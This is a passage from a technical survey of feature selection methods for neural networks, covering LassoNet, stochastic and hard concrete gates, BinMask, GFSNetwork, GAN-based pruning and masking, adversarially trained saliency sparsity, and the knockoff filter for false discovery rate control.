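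High accuracy doesn't show that the selected features are relevant, so Lemhadri and colleagues also tested LassoNet on the Boston housing data after adding 13 columns of random noise to its 13 features. The test error was lowest with 13 features selected, 12 of which were original features. One noise column among 13 is a false discovery proportion of about 8%, but this result comes from a single data set, and independent noise is the easiest kind of irrelevant feature to reject. The test also counts all 13 original features as correct, although some may be null.

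Lemhadri and colleagues write that this result confirms LassoNet's ability to perform "controlled feature selection", but the method does not limit the expected share of null features among those it selects. They warn in their discussion that LassoNet provides no p-values or other measure of statistical significance, and that its selections need hypothesis tests or analysis by someone who knows the field.

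LassoNet can also select features without a response variable, by training the network to reconstruct all the features from a few. Each feature has a vector of direct weights, one for each output, and a group lasso penalty removes all of a feature's weights together. Lemhadri and colleagues used this version to fill in missing mouse protein measurements. With about 40 of the 77 proteins, it was as accurate as Soft-Impute, a standard method, given all 77.

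*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are* (2023) tested selection methods on a synthetic problem in which the response depends nonlinearly on four features. LassoNet was among the three best methods, but only random forests, which average many decision trees, placed more than 60% of the relevant features in their top four with as many as 2,048 features in total. The other methods did comparably well only with 16.

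### Stochastic gates

The lasso penalizes the size of each weight, so it shrinks the weights it keeps. Penalizing the number of features used would avoid this, because the penalty for each feature would be the same whether its weights were large or small. But the number of features changes in whole steps, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

Yamada and colleagues (2018), in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, get around this by making the switches random during training. They multiply feature $d$ by a gate

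$$z_d = \max(0,\, \min(1,\, \mu_d + \epsilon_d)),$$

where $\mu_d$ is a learned number and $\epsilon_d$ is fresh random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. Clipping at 0 and 1 means that the gate is often exactly closed or exactly open. The probability that it is at least partly open is $\Phi(\mu_d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training minimizes the expected prediction error plus

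$$\lambda \sum_d \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is $\lambda$ times the expected number of open gates. Unlike the count itself, this expected number changes smoothly with $\mu_d$.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$. Each gate starts at $\mu_d = 0.5$, where it is exactly 0 in 16% of draws, exactly 1 in another 16%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest. It is therefore open (nonzero) in 84% of draws and adds $0.84\lambda$ to the penalty. If training lowers $\mu_d$ to −0.5, the gate is open in only 16% of draws and adds $0.16\lambda$.

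The gradient for $\mu_d$ has two parts:

$$\frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_d^{(k)}}\,\frac{\partial z_d^{(k)}}{\partial \mu_d} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu_d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of random draws per step and $\varphi$ is the normal density. The first part estimates how opening the gate further would change the prediction error. The factor $\partial z_d/\partial \mu_d$ is 1 when the draw falls between 0 and 1, and 0 when it is clipped. The second part is the pressure to close. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it is about $0.80\lambda$ at $\mu_d = 0$ but only $0.11\lambda$ at $\mu_d = 1$. A gate that is already fully open feels little pressure, whereas the lasso pushes just as hard on a large weight as on a small one.

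The noise also lets removed features return. Without it, a gate with a negative $\mu_d$ would stay at 0 and receive no gradient from the prediction error, so a feature removed by mistake early in training would be lost. With noise, a gate at $\mu_d = -0.5$ still opens in one draw out of six, and the gradient from the prediction error can then raise $\mu_d$. In a linear regression example from Yamada and colleagues, a relevant feature's gate closed early and reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data.

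Noise also discourages rescaling. A network could keep a feature with a small penalty by holding $\mu_d$ near zero and multiplying the feature's first-layer weights by 20. But the gate would still vary between 0 and 1 from draw to draw, and the large weights would amplify this variation into prediction errors.

After training, Yamada and colleagues remove the noise and set each gate to $\max(0, \min(1, \mu_d))$. In their synthetic experiments, these values converged to 0 or 1. When the signal is weak, training until the gates settle can overfit the rest of the network, so they recommend stopping early and keeping the features whose gates exceed a cutoff such as 0.5. The list of selected features then depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 drops a feature whose gate is 0.3, even though a network can recover all the information in the feature from 0.3 times its value.

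Yamada and colleagues also give a theoretical justification for random gates. Suppose that exactly $k$ features each carry information about the response that all the other features lack, and that the remaining features add nothing to those $k$. Then finding the $k$ features that carry the most information about the response is equivalent to finding the best opening probabilities for independent on-off gates, with at most $k$ gates open on average. The result assumes full knowledge of the data distribution and does not guarantee what gradient descent will find in a finite sample. The first assumption also fails if any of the $k$ features has an exact duplicate.

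In one experiment, Yamada and colleagues tested stochastic gates on 600 examples with 500 features, 5 of which determined the class. The gates identified the relevant features more accurately than the lasso, two penalized networks and three tree-based methods, as measured by a score combining precision and recall. In a second version, 15 further features were random combinations of the 5 relevant ones. The gates selected exactly 5 features over a wide range of $\lambda$.

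### Hard concrete gates

Stochastic gates adapt an earlier idea from network compression. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) put gates on weights or whole units to make networks smaller and faster. In their experiments, each input to a fully connected layer has its own gate, so the first layer's gates select features.

Their hard concrete gate uses a different kind of noise. It starts with a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

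$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right),$$

where the sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is learned, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the values crowd towards the two ends. Since $s$ never reaches 0 or 1, the method stretches it to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, and then clips it. With $\log\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gate is exactly 0 in 23% of draws and exactly 1 in another 23%. As with stochastic gates, the penalty is the probability that the gate is open, and a fixed value replaces the random one after training.

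The hard concrete gate and the stochastic gate differ mainly in their noise, which is logistic in the first and normal in the second. Yamada and colleagues argue that the logistic distribution's heavier tails make the gradients more variable, so different runs select different features. This is a serious problem when the goal is to identify features, but it hardly matters for compression, where any sufficiently small network will do.

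To test this, they trained networks to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels, with 20 random starting points for each kind of gate. Average accuracy was similar, at 92.4% for stochastic gates and 91.7% for hard concrete gates. However, the hard concrete gates selected pixels much less consistently across runs, and the variance in the number of pixels selected was 3.8, compared with 1 for stochastic gates.

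They also predicted survival in a breast cancer data set with 221 genetic and clinical variables. The measure was the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order of survival. Guessing gives 0.5. Stochastic gates reached 0.633 with only 2 variables, and hard concrete gates reached 0.615 with an average of 14. The same kind of network without selection reached 0.612, a linear model with a lasso penalty reached 0.580 with 44 variables, and a random forest with all 221 reached 0.626. Two variables were enough to predict about as well as any model in the comparison, but this does not make the other 219 null. Some may add a little information, but too little to outweigh the penalty for an open gate.

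### Gates without noise

*Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask* (Jia and Rinard, 2023) removes the randomness from the gates. BinMask stores a hidden number for each feature and sets the gate to 1 if the number is at least zero and to 0 otherwise. This step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust the hidden number. BinMask instead uses the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient for the gate and applies it unchanged to the hidden number.

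For an open gate, the gradient balances the feature's contribution to the predictions against the penalty $\lambda$. For a closed gate, the penalty term is zero, and the rest of the gradient estimates whether reopening the gate would reduce the error. BinMask can therefore restore features without noise, and restored features still have their first-layer weights. Jia and Rinard acknowledge that the straight-through estimator lacks a rigorous theoretical foundation, although it works well in practice.

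Gates can still flip from one step to the next, so BinMask keeps a running average of each gate and selects the features whose average is at least 0.5. A user who wants an exact number of features has to search for a suitable $\lambda$, which took 1.7 attempts on average.

Jia and Rinard compared BinMask with stochastic gates, LassoNet and the Fisher score on five data sets, using two kinds of network for one of them. BinMask had the best average accuracy in five of the six comparisons. They counted a run as converged if no more than 20% of its gate values were between 0.15 and 0.85. BinMask converged in 75.00% of its runs, compared with 8.86% for stochastic gates.

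By contrast, Yamada and colleagues saw the gates converge cleanly on synthetic data. The settings may be part of the reason. Jia and Rinard ran stochastic gates with the default settings and trained for 10 passes through the handwritten digits and 100 passes through the other data. But for BinMask, they lowered the starting value of the hidden numbers from 0.3 to 0.02, because the networks otherwise overfitted before any gate closed. Still, the result shows that someone who uses stochastic gates with the default settings on real data may end up with many half-open gates and no clear list of selected features.

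Liu, Atashgahi and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Ensemble Gradient Information from Sparse Neural Networks*, used both LassoNet and stochastic gates as baselines for their own method, so they had no stake in which of the two did better. They trained a support vector machine, which is not a neural network, on the features each method chose. LassoNet did better on four of nine data sets, stochastic gates did better on another four, and the two tied on the ninth, so neither is a safe default for every kind of data. Some of the differences were large. On spoken letters, LassoNet's features gave an accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 80.8% for stochastic gates, while on handwritten digits stochastic gates led by 94.1% to 86.4%.

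### GFSNetwork and redundant features

Wydmański and Śmieja (2025), in *GFSNetwork*, use a second, small network to produce the gates. It takes a learned vector as input, the same for every example, and outputs a score $w_i$ for each feature. The gate is then

$$m_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{w_i + g_i}{\tau}\right),$$

where $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during training. At the initial temperature of 2, a feature with a total score of 1 has a gate of 0.62, so even poorly rated features contribute and can improve their scores. The temperature falls by 0.3% after each pass through the data. After 1,000 passes it is about 0.1, and the same total score gives a gate above 0.999. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the average gate, and the final list contains every feature with a positive score.

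Wydmański and Śmieja tested GFSNetwork on seven classification data sets, after adding enough artificial features to each to make up half the total. They compared it with nine other selection methods and with no selection, and ranked all eleven by the accuracy of a network trained on the chosen features.

| Added features | Median rank, GFSNetwork | Median rank, LassoNet | Median rank, random forest | Median rank, no selection |
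|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Noisy copies of real features | 2.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Products of real features | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

GFSNetwork had the best median rank when the added features were noise or noisy copies. When they were products of real features, it ranked no better than using all the features. Wydmański and Śmieja attribute this to redundancy, since each product repeats information that the original features already contain. The task is then to choose an efficient subset from groups of overlapping features, but their method has no mechanism for comparing features within a group. Using all the features also does relatively well here because the added products are not pure noise.

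Redundant features are difficult for any method with one gate per feature. For the two lactate readings in the hospital example, the penalty is about $2\lambda$ with both gates open and $\lambda$ with one open, so training closes one of them. Which one closes can depend on the initial weights or on a few random draws early in training. Once the network has adapted to one reading, the other adds little information, so its gate stays closed. The successful experiment by Yamada and colleagues with 15 redundant features was easier in one respect, because five features could replace all the others, while replacing those five took several combinations.

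Wydmański and Śmieja applied GFSNetwork to 24 data sets on the microbes in human samples, most with between 300 and 720 features. It kept an average of 5.8% of the features, and across the data sets the change in accuracy was not statistically significant. Some individual data sets changed a lot, however, with the score rising from 0.652 to 0.871 on one and falling from 0.817 to 0.533 on another. The running time barely increased with the number of features, which is an advantage over methods that examine features one at a time.

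### Gates in noisy medical data

Gates are most useful when many features are pure noise. In *GRAFT*, Ashhad, Hoehndorf and Henao (2026) built stochastic gates into a survival model that, like LassoNet, adds a linear part to a neural network. They tested it on data from 2,232 breast cancer patients, with and without ten added noise features for every real one. Without the added noise, gates brought no benefit, and the concordance index was 0.673 with them and 0.676 without. With the added noise, the index was 0.669 with gates but 0.618 without, which was worse than the 0.631 of a purely linear model.

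The same model did worse than a standard linear survival model on data from 1,151 patients with HIV, of whom only about 92 had the event of interest (concordance index 0.730 versus 0.764). Ashhad and colleagues mainly blame the step that fills in event times for the other patients, which needs enough observed events nearby. They recommend simpler models when fewer than about 10% of patients have the event.

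All of these gates are the same for every example, so they can produce only a global selection. Selecting different features for different patients requires gates that depend on the input.

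## Adversarial training that makes networks or inputs sparse

Researchers call two different kinds of training "adversarial", and both can produce sparsity. One trains a GAN, which pairs a generator with a discriminator. The other trains a single network on inputs with small changes chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible.

### Pruning a network with a discriminator

Lin, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Optimal Structured CNN Pruning via Generative Adversarial Learning*, use a GAN to shrink trained image classifiers. They keep the original network fixed and train a copy. In the copy, a learned number $m_i$ multiplies the output of each structure, which may be a channel (the output of one filter), a branch (one of several parallel paths through a layer) or a block (a group of layers that a shortcut connection bypasses). A structure with $m_i = 0$ contributes nothing, so they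 can delete it.

The copy plays the part of the generator. The discriminator $D$ receives the final output of one of the two networks, before its conversion into class probabilities, and estimates the probability that it came from the original. If $f_b$ is the original network and $f_g$ the copy, with weights $W$, the copy minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(f_g(x)))\big] + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x \|f_b(x) - f_g(x)\|_2^2 + \frac12\|W\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|,$$

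where $n$ is the number of images in a batch. The first term falls as the discriminator mistakes the copy's outputs for the original's, and the second pulls the two outputs together image by image. The last term is a lasso penalty on the mask. The penalty on $W$ limits the rescaling problem, which here would arise between the mask and the weights. No term involves the correct labels, so the method also works on unlabelled images.

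A discriminator that too easily distinguishes the copy's outputs from the original network's gives the copy little useful gradient. Lin and colleagues therefore add $\mathbb{E}[\log D(f_g(x))]$ to the quantity that the discriminator maximizes. This raises the discriminator's optimal score from 0 to 1/2 for an output that only the copy produces.

The mask needs a proximal step for the same reason first-layer weights do. With plain gradient descent, no $m_i$ reached exactly zero, so the researchers deleted every structure whose $m_i$ was below 0.0001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this raised the error of a 56-layer network from 9.67% to 89.14%, about the same as guessing. With proximal steps, deleting the zeroed structures left the error at 9.64%, and further training lowered it to 8.42%. The resulting network used 60% less computation and 66% fewer parameters than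 the original, but the original's error was lower, at 6.74%. A milder penalty removed 10 of the network's 27 blocks and 38% of the computation, and the error after further training was 6.62%.

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the strongest pruning of a 50-layer network cut the computation by a factor of 3.7 and the parameters from 25.5 million to 10.2 million. The correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 10.88% of images, up from 7.13% before pruning. The discriminator contributed to these methods' accuracy, since without it the error of the heavily pruned 56-layer network was 10.98% instead of 8.42%.

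Even so, the surviving structures may not be the important ones. In GoogLeNet, a network with parallel branches, the method removed 14 of 36 branches and reached an error of 5.44%. Randomly removing the same number of branches from each module gave 5.46%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network can recover from the removal because it spreads information over many units.

None of this selects input features. The smallest network that Lin and colleagues trained on handwritten digits kept only 2 of its 20 first-layer filters, but each filter still slides over the whole image, so any pixel can affect the output. If the same mask were applied to the pixels, it would be a gate of the kind described earlier, with a discriminator added to the training objective.

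### A generator of image masks

A GAN can select inputs if the generator produces a mask for the image. *Interpreting Image Classifiers by Generating Discrete Masks* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2022) replaces the discriminator with the classifier to be explained. The generator assigns each part of the image a probability of being kept, and sampling from these probabilities gives a mask of zeros and ones. The classifier then scores the mask $m$. The score $R(m)$ is high if the classifier responds to the visible part of the image much as it does to the full image.

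Because the random draw has no slope, gradients cannot pass through it to the generator. Yuan and colleagues use policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, which relies on the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R(m)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(m)\, \nabla \log p(m)\big],$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability of drawing the mask $m$. The right-hand side requires only the scores of sampled masks and the generator's own probabilities. In effect, training makes high-scoring masks more likely. The number of possible masks is enormous, so the method also uses the classifier's gradients to narrow the search. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (2024) trains an explainer for images and text with policy gradient too, mainly to save time, and reports a cut of over 97% in the time needed per explanation.

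Yuan and colleagues report better results than existing methods on ImageNet photographs. Their method also passes the model randomization test, in which researchers replace a classifier's trained weights with random ones and check whether the explanations change. An explanation that stayed the same could not depend on what the classifier learned. However, a mask can pass this test and still omit pixels that the classifier uses.

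The resulting mask selects features for a single input and concerns the classifier, so if the classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a good mask should keep the water. A mask that preserves the prediction may still leave out features that influenced it, because half of a symmetrical object may be enough. Such a mask can therefore differ from one that hides the parts whose removal most damages the classification. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) distinguishes these two kinds of mask. A generator may also reveal the class through the shape of its mask, which is a problem for many methods that select features separately for each input.

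### What a discriminator's sensitivity measures

*Feature Selection via GANs (GANFS)* (Patel, 2025) ranks the features of a whole data set to help detect denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a server with traffic. The data have 81 features per network connection, and the response is whether the connection belongs to an attack.

Patel trains a GAN on attack traffic alone, discards the generator, and measures how much the discriminator's output changes when one feature changes. The score of feature $i$ is

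$$\frac{1}{2NK}\sum_x \sum_{f} \Big(|D(x) - D(x + f\Delta_i e_i)| + |D(x) - D(x - f\Delta_i e_i)|\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of attack samples, $e_i$ changes only feature $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is a step size for that feature. The factor $f$ takes the $K = 5$ values 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Features are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a change that would leave this range stops at its edge.

The response plays no part in this score, because every training example is an attack. For given real and generated samples with densities $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, the best possible discriminator is

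$$D(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

The formula does not include normal traffic, and the score depends on where the generator still fails to imitate attacks. If the generator imitates them perfectly, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere and every feature scores zero, including those that separate attacks from normal traffic.

Suppose that attacks have two independent features, the packet rate and a flag, and that only the packet rate distinguishes them from normal traffic. If the generator matches the distribution of the packet rate exactly but not that of the flag, the density of the packet rate cancels from the numerator and denominator of $D$. The flag then gets a positive score and the packet rate gets zero, even though the flag is the null feature.

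The step size also biases the scores toward features with few distinct values. Patel suggests setting $\Delta_i$ to the average gap between neighbouring distinct values of the feature. For a feature with only the values 0 and 1, the gap is 1, so most of the changes flip it completely. For a feature with 10,001 evenly spaced values, the gap is 0.0001, and even the largest change moves it by only 0.001. If the discriminator's output had the same slope in both, the first feature would score about 1,200 times as high as the second. This may be why Patel's top 20 includes the protocol, which has few possible values, and six features that record flags, with the count of "urgent" flags ranked first.

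The classification results do not support the ranking. Patel writes that GANFS outperformed older methods, but the best random forest using its features had an accuracy of 99.9995%, compared with 99.9998% for features chosen by mutual information, a measure of each feature's dependence on the response. All the methods are so close to 100% that it is hard to tell from these data which is better. Rankings also varied slightly between runs. The method's software library, *GANFS* on PyPI, returns the top $k$ features, and the user has to choose $k$.

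Training the discriminator to separate attacks from normal traffic would make use of the response, but the discriminator would then be an ordinary classifier, and the GAN would be unnecessary. GANs that generate knockoffs avoid this problem because they only have to imitate the features, and a separate step uses the response.

### Training on worst-case inputs

Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a network misclassify it. The second kind of adversarial training, which has no generator, tries to prevent this by replacing each training example $x$ with $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed change that most increases the error. Usually, each feature can change by at most $\varepsilon$.

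In a linear model, this rule produces a lasso penalty. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the error be $g(-y\,w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a nondecreasing function, as in logistic regression. The change $\delta$ adds $-y\sum_j w_j\delta_j$ to the argument of $g$. Each term of the sum depends on a different feature, so the worst case maximizes them separately. Choosing $\delta_j = -y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\,\varepsilon$ makes each term equal to $\varepsilon|w_j|$, and the worst-case error is

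$$g\Big(\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j| - y\,w^\top x\Big).$$

With weights of 2, −0.5 and 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the change reduces the margin, $y\,w^\top x$, by $0.2 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.26$. Setting the smallest weight to zero would make this reduction 0.01 smaller. If the total length $\|\delta\|_2$ were limited to 0.1 instead, the margin would fall by $0.1\,\|w\|_2$, or about 0.206, and removing the smallest weight would lower that by only about 0.0002. As with a ridge penalty, there would be almost no pressure to shrink a small weight exactly to zero.

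This penalty is inside $g$, unlike an ordinary lasso penalty. In logistic regression, $g$ is almost flat for examples the model classifies correctly by a wide margin, so the penalty acts mainly through the harder examples.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, work out what this does during training. After centring each feature midway between its averages in the two classes, they define its strength as $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$. If a feature is independent of the others given the label, an average training step changes the size of its nonzero weight by at most a positive multiple of

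$$a_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) - \varepsilon.$$

The weight of a feature whose strength is below $\varepsilon$ in absolute value therefore shrinks on average. But if the weight is exactly zero, the average step pushes it away from zero in the direction of $a_i$. Without a proximal step, weak features tend to keep small weights instead of being removed.

A feature can also be strongly associated with the outcome but irrelevant, or null, as the bedside lactate reading is for sepsis in the hospital example. Because the two lactate readings depend on each other, the theorem covers only their combined shrinkage and does not determine which one keeps its weight.

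### Sparse gradients in deep networks

When the input $x$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, a network's output becomes approximately $f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top\delta$, where the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ contains the slope of the output with respect to each feature. By the same argument as before, the worst change of at most $\varepsilon$ per feature moves the output by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$. Training against such changes therefore resembles adding a lasso penalty on the gradient at each example. A saliency map is a picture of this gradient with one value per pixel, so the training should make saliency maps sparse.

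Chalasani and colleagues tested the prediction with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input and multiply the average by the difference between the two inputs. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is higher when a few features have most of the total attribution. The table shows how much adversarial training raised this index compared with ordinary training, and how much it reduced accuracy.

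| Data set | Model | Sparsity gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Sparsity gain, lasso | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep network | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

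In logistic regression, the two methods gave similar sparsity, as the formula for linear models suggests. In deep networks, the lasso produced much less sparsity, probably because zeros scattered among the weights leave most pixels with some path to the output. The comparison omits the group lasso on first-layer weights, which would have been a stronger baseline.

The theory of Chalasani and colleagues covers only models with one layer. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended it to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They let the number of examples and hidden units grow while $\varepsilon$ and the penalty on large weights shrink to zero in a fixed ratio. Under these conditions, the trained networks approach, at least along a subsequence, a classifier $f$ with the lowest possible expected error. Where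 several classifiers achieve that error, the limit is one that minimizes

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, p(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f],$$

where $p$ is the density of the inputs, $[f]$ measures the size of the weights needed to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the two penalties. Adversarial training in this regime chooses among equally accurate classifiers, and it favours those with sparse gradients.

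The theorem assumes that training reaches a minimum or comes very close, and that the inputs have a positive density throughout their domain, which is doubtful for photographs. It applies to a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard form only for particular error functions, though the two gave very similar results in experiments on CIFAR-10.

Lunk and colleagues then tested deeper networks, with 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. As $\varepsilon$ increased, the gradients became smaller and a larger share of their components fell below a fixed threshold. Shrinking the whole gradient can have the same effect, but the Hoyer index, which does not change under such rescaling, increased too. The index did not increase when the rule limited the total length of the change to the input, which supports the lasso explanation.

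A sparse saliency map is not a list of features selected for the whole network. The penalty does not require the same pixels to be unimportant in every image, so the network can still use all of them. A zero slope also does not show that a feature is unimportant for a particular input. For example, the slope is zero for the hospital patient with a bedside reading of 6, but a reading of 1 would change the score. Adversarial training also changes the network, so the resulting sparse maps do not explain the network that ordinary training would have produced.

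Only two methods in this section, the mask generator and GANFS, choose input features, and neither limits the share of null features among those it chooses. Setting such a limit requires knowing something about the scores that null features receive. The fourth feature in Patel's ranking has a score of 0.0107, but GANFS offers no way to estimate how often a null feature would score that high.

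## How the knockoff filter limits false discoveries

The standard way to judge a feature's score is by its p-value, the probability that a null feature would score at least as high. Given valid p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects features by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with a cutoff that rises with its rank. With 1,000 features and a target FDR of 0.1, for example, it selects the ten features with the smallest p-values if the tenth is at most 0.001 and no later one meets its own cutoff. If the p-values are independent, the FDR stays at or below the target.

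### Why p-values are hard to get from a network

Computing a p-value requires the distribution of a feature's score when the feature is null. A network's score for a feature, such as the length of its first-layer weight vector, depends on the architecture, the random starting weights, when training stops and all the other features. There is no general formula for the score's distribution.

Standard p-value formulas can fail even for logistic regression. Candès and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets with 500 examples, 200 features and a response that was a coin flip unrelated to any feature. The textbook p-value for one feature was below 5% in 16.9% of the data sets and below 0.1% in 1.5% of them. When 20 other features did affect the response, the p-value was below 0.1% in 2.3% of the data sets. The size of the error depends on effects that the analyst does not know, so there is no simple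 correction. Using ten times as many examples and features did not help.

Simulation can replace the formula if the distribution of the features is known. The conditional randomization test, also from Candès and colleagues, repeatedly replaces one feature with random values drawn from its distribution given the other features, and recomputes the score each time. The share of these simulated scores that are at least as high as the real one is a valid p-value. But with 10,000 features, a target FDR of 0.1 and 20 features selected, the p-value cutoff is 0.0002, and estimating p-values that small takes at least about 5,000 simulations per selected feature. If every simulation requires retraining the network, the 20 features alone require about 100,000 training runs.

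To use the knockoff filter, the analyst makes an artificial copy of every feature, trains a single model on the features and copies together, and compares each feature's score with its copy's. A null feature is equally likely to score higher or lower than its copy. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes each comparison as a p-value that is 1/2 if the feature scores higher and 1 if its copy does. One such p-value is very weak evidence, but many together are enough to estimate an error rate.

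Shuffling each feature's values among the examples does not produce suitable copies. Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, tried this with 300 examples and 100 correlated features, 30 of them relevant. They shuffled whole rows, which preserved the correlations among the copies but broke their correlations with the real features. A null feature that correlates with relevant ones tends to score higher than its shuffled copy, which does not correlate with them. With a target FDR of 20%, the actual rate was 45.61% for shuffled copies and 12.29% for knockoffs.

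### Fixed features or random features

The original method of Barber and Candès is for linear models. It assumes that

$$y = X\beta + z,$$

where $X$ is the table of data with one column per feature, and the noise $z$ is normally distributed with the same variance for every example. Feature $j$ is null if $\beta_j = 0$. The method treats $X$ as fixed, so only the noise is random, and it requires no knowledge of how the features arose or how large the noise is. After scaling each column to length 1, the analyst computes a table of knockoffs $\tilde X$ with

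$$\tilde X^\top \tilde X = X^\top X, \qquad X^\top \tilde X = X^\top X - \mathrm{diag}(s).$$

The knockoffs have the same inner products with one another as the original features do. Each knockoff also has the same inner product with every other feature as its original does. The inner product of knockoff $j$ with its original is $s_j$ less than the original's inner product with itself.

This construction needs at least twice as many examples as features, so a study of 5,000 genes would need at least 10,000 patients. With fewer examples, but still more than features, an approximate version works if the analyst can estimate the noise level well. The feature scores can depend only on the inner products of the columns with one another and with the response. This rules out scores from an ordinary neural network, which learns from individual examples.

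Candès and colleagues introduced model-X knockoffs, which remove these restrictions. The response may depend on the features in any way, there may be more features than examples, and the scores can come from any model. In exchange, the examples must be independent draws from one population, and the analyst must know the joint distribution of the features. The guarantee now relies on randomness in the features instead of the noise.

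Sometimes knowledge about the distribution of the features is available, as in genetic crossing experiments, where the experimenter controls the distribution, or in studies with many additional examples that lack a response. Hemerik mentions a data set of 377,749 genetic variants, where variants on different chromosomes are roughly independent and scientists know something about the correlations within a chromosome. Candès and colleagues used such knowledge to analyse a British study of Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis, although the higher count alone does not show that the extra discoveries are real. *Network knockoffs* (2026) notes that the distribution is generally unknown. Analysts then have to estimate it, and a poor estimate can push the FDR above its target.

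### Making the copies

Model-X knockoffs $\tilde X = (\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_p)$ must meet two conditions. One is the swap property: exchanging any set $S$ of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged,

$$(X, \tilde X)_{\mathrm{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". With three features and $S = \{2, 3\}$, for example, $(X_1, \tilde X_2, \tilde X_3, \tilde X_1, X_2, X_3)$ must have the same distribution as $(X_1, X_2, X_3, \tilde X_1, \tilde X_2, \tilde X_3)$. The other condition is that the knockoffs carry no information about the response beyond what the features carry,

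$$\tilde X \perp Y \mid X.$$

This holds automatically if the analyst makes the knockoffs without looking at the response.

If the features are independent, a fresh random draw from the same distribution will do. If they follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the features and knockoffs together should be normal with covariance matrix

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s) \\ \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s) & \Sigma \end{pmatrix}.$$

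Swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves $G$ unchanged, and $G$ fully determines the distribution, so the swap property holds. To make the knockoffs for an example with feature values $x$, written as a row, the analyst draws them from a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } x - x\,\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(s), \qquad \text{covariance } 2\,\mathrm{diag}(s) - \mathrm{diag}(s)\,\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(s).$$

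$G$ is a valid covariance matrix only if every $s_j$ is nonnegative and $2\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s)$ has no negative eigenvalues.

Take two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Here $s_1 = s_2 = 1$ is allowed, and the formulas give

$$\tilde x_1 = \frac{2x_2 - x_1}{3} + e, \qquad \tilde x_2 = \frac{2x_1 - x_2}{3} + e,$$

where $e$ is random noise with variance 2/3, the same in both equations. Each knockoff has variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 with the other feature and with the other knockoff, and a correlation of 0 with its own feature. A low correlation between a feature and its knockoff makes it easier to tell the two apart. If the features had a correlation of 0.95, equal values of $s_1$ and $s_2$ could be at most 0.1, and each knockoff would have a correlation of at least 0.9 with its own feature.

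For other known distributions, Candès and colleagues give an exact procedure that makes the knockoffs one at a time. It draws each knockoff from the conditional distribution of its feature given all the other features and the knockoffs already made. They warn that computing these conditional distributions may be complicated.

### Why null features have random signs

Once the knockoffs exist, the analyst computes a knockoff statistic $W_j$ for each feature, which should be large and positive when the feature matters more than its knockoff. It has to obey the flip-sign rule: exchanging feature $j$ with its knockoff changes the sign of $W_j$ and leaves all the other statistics as they were. One choice is to fit a lasso to the features and knockoffs together and set

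$$W_j = |\hat b_j| - |\hat b_{j+p}|,$$

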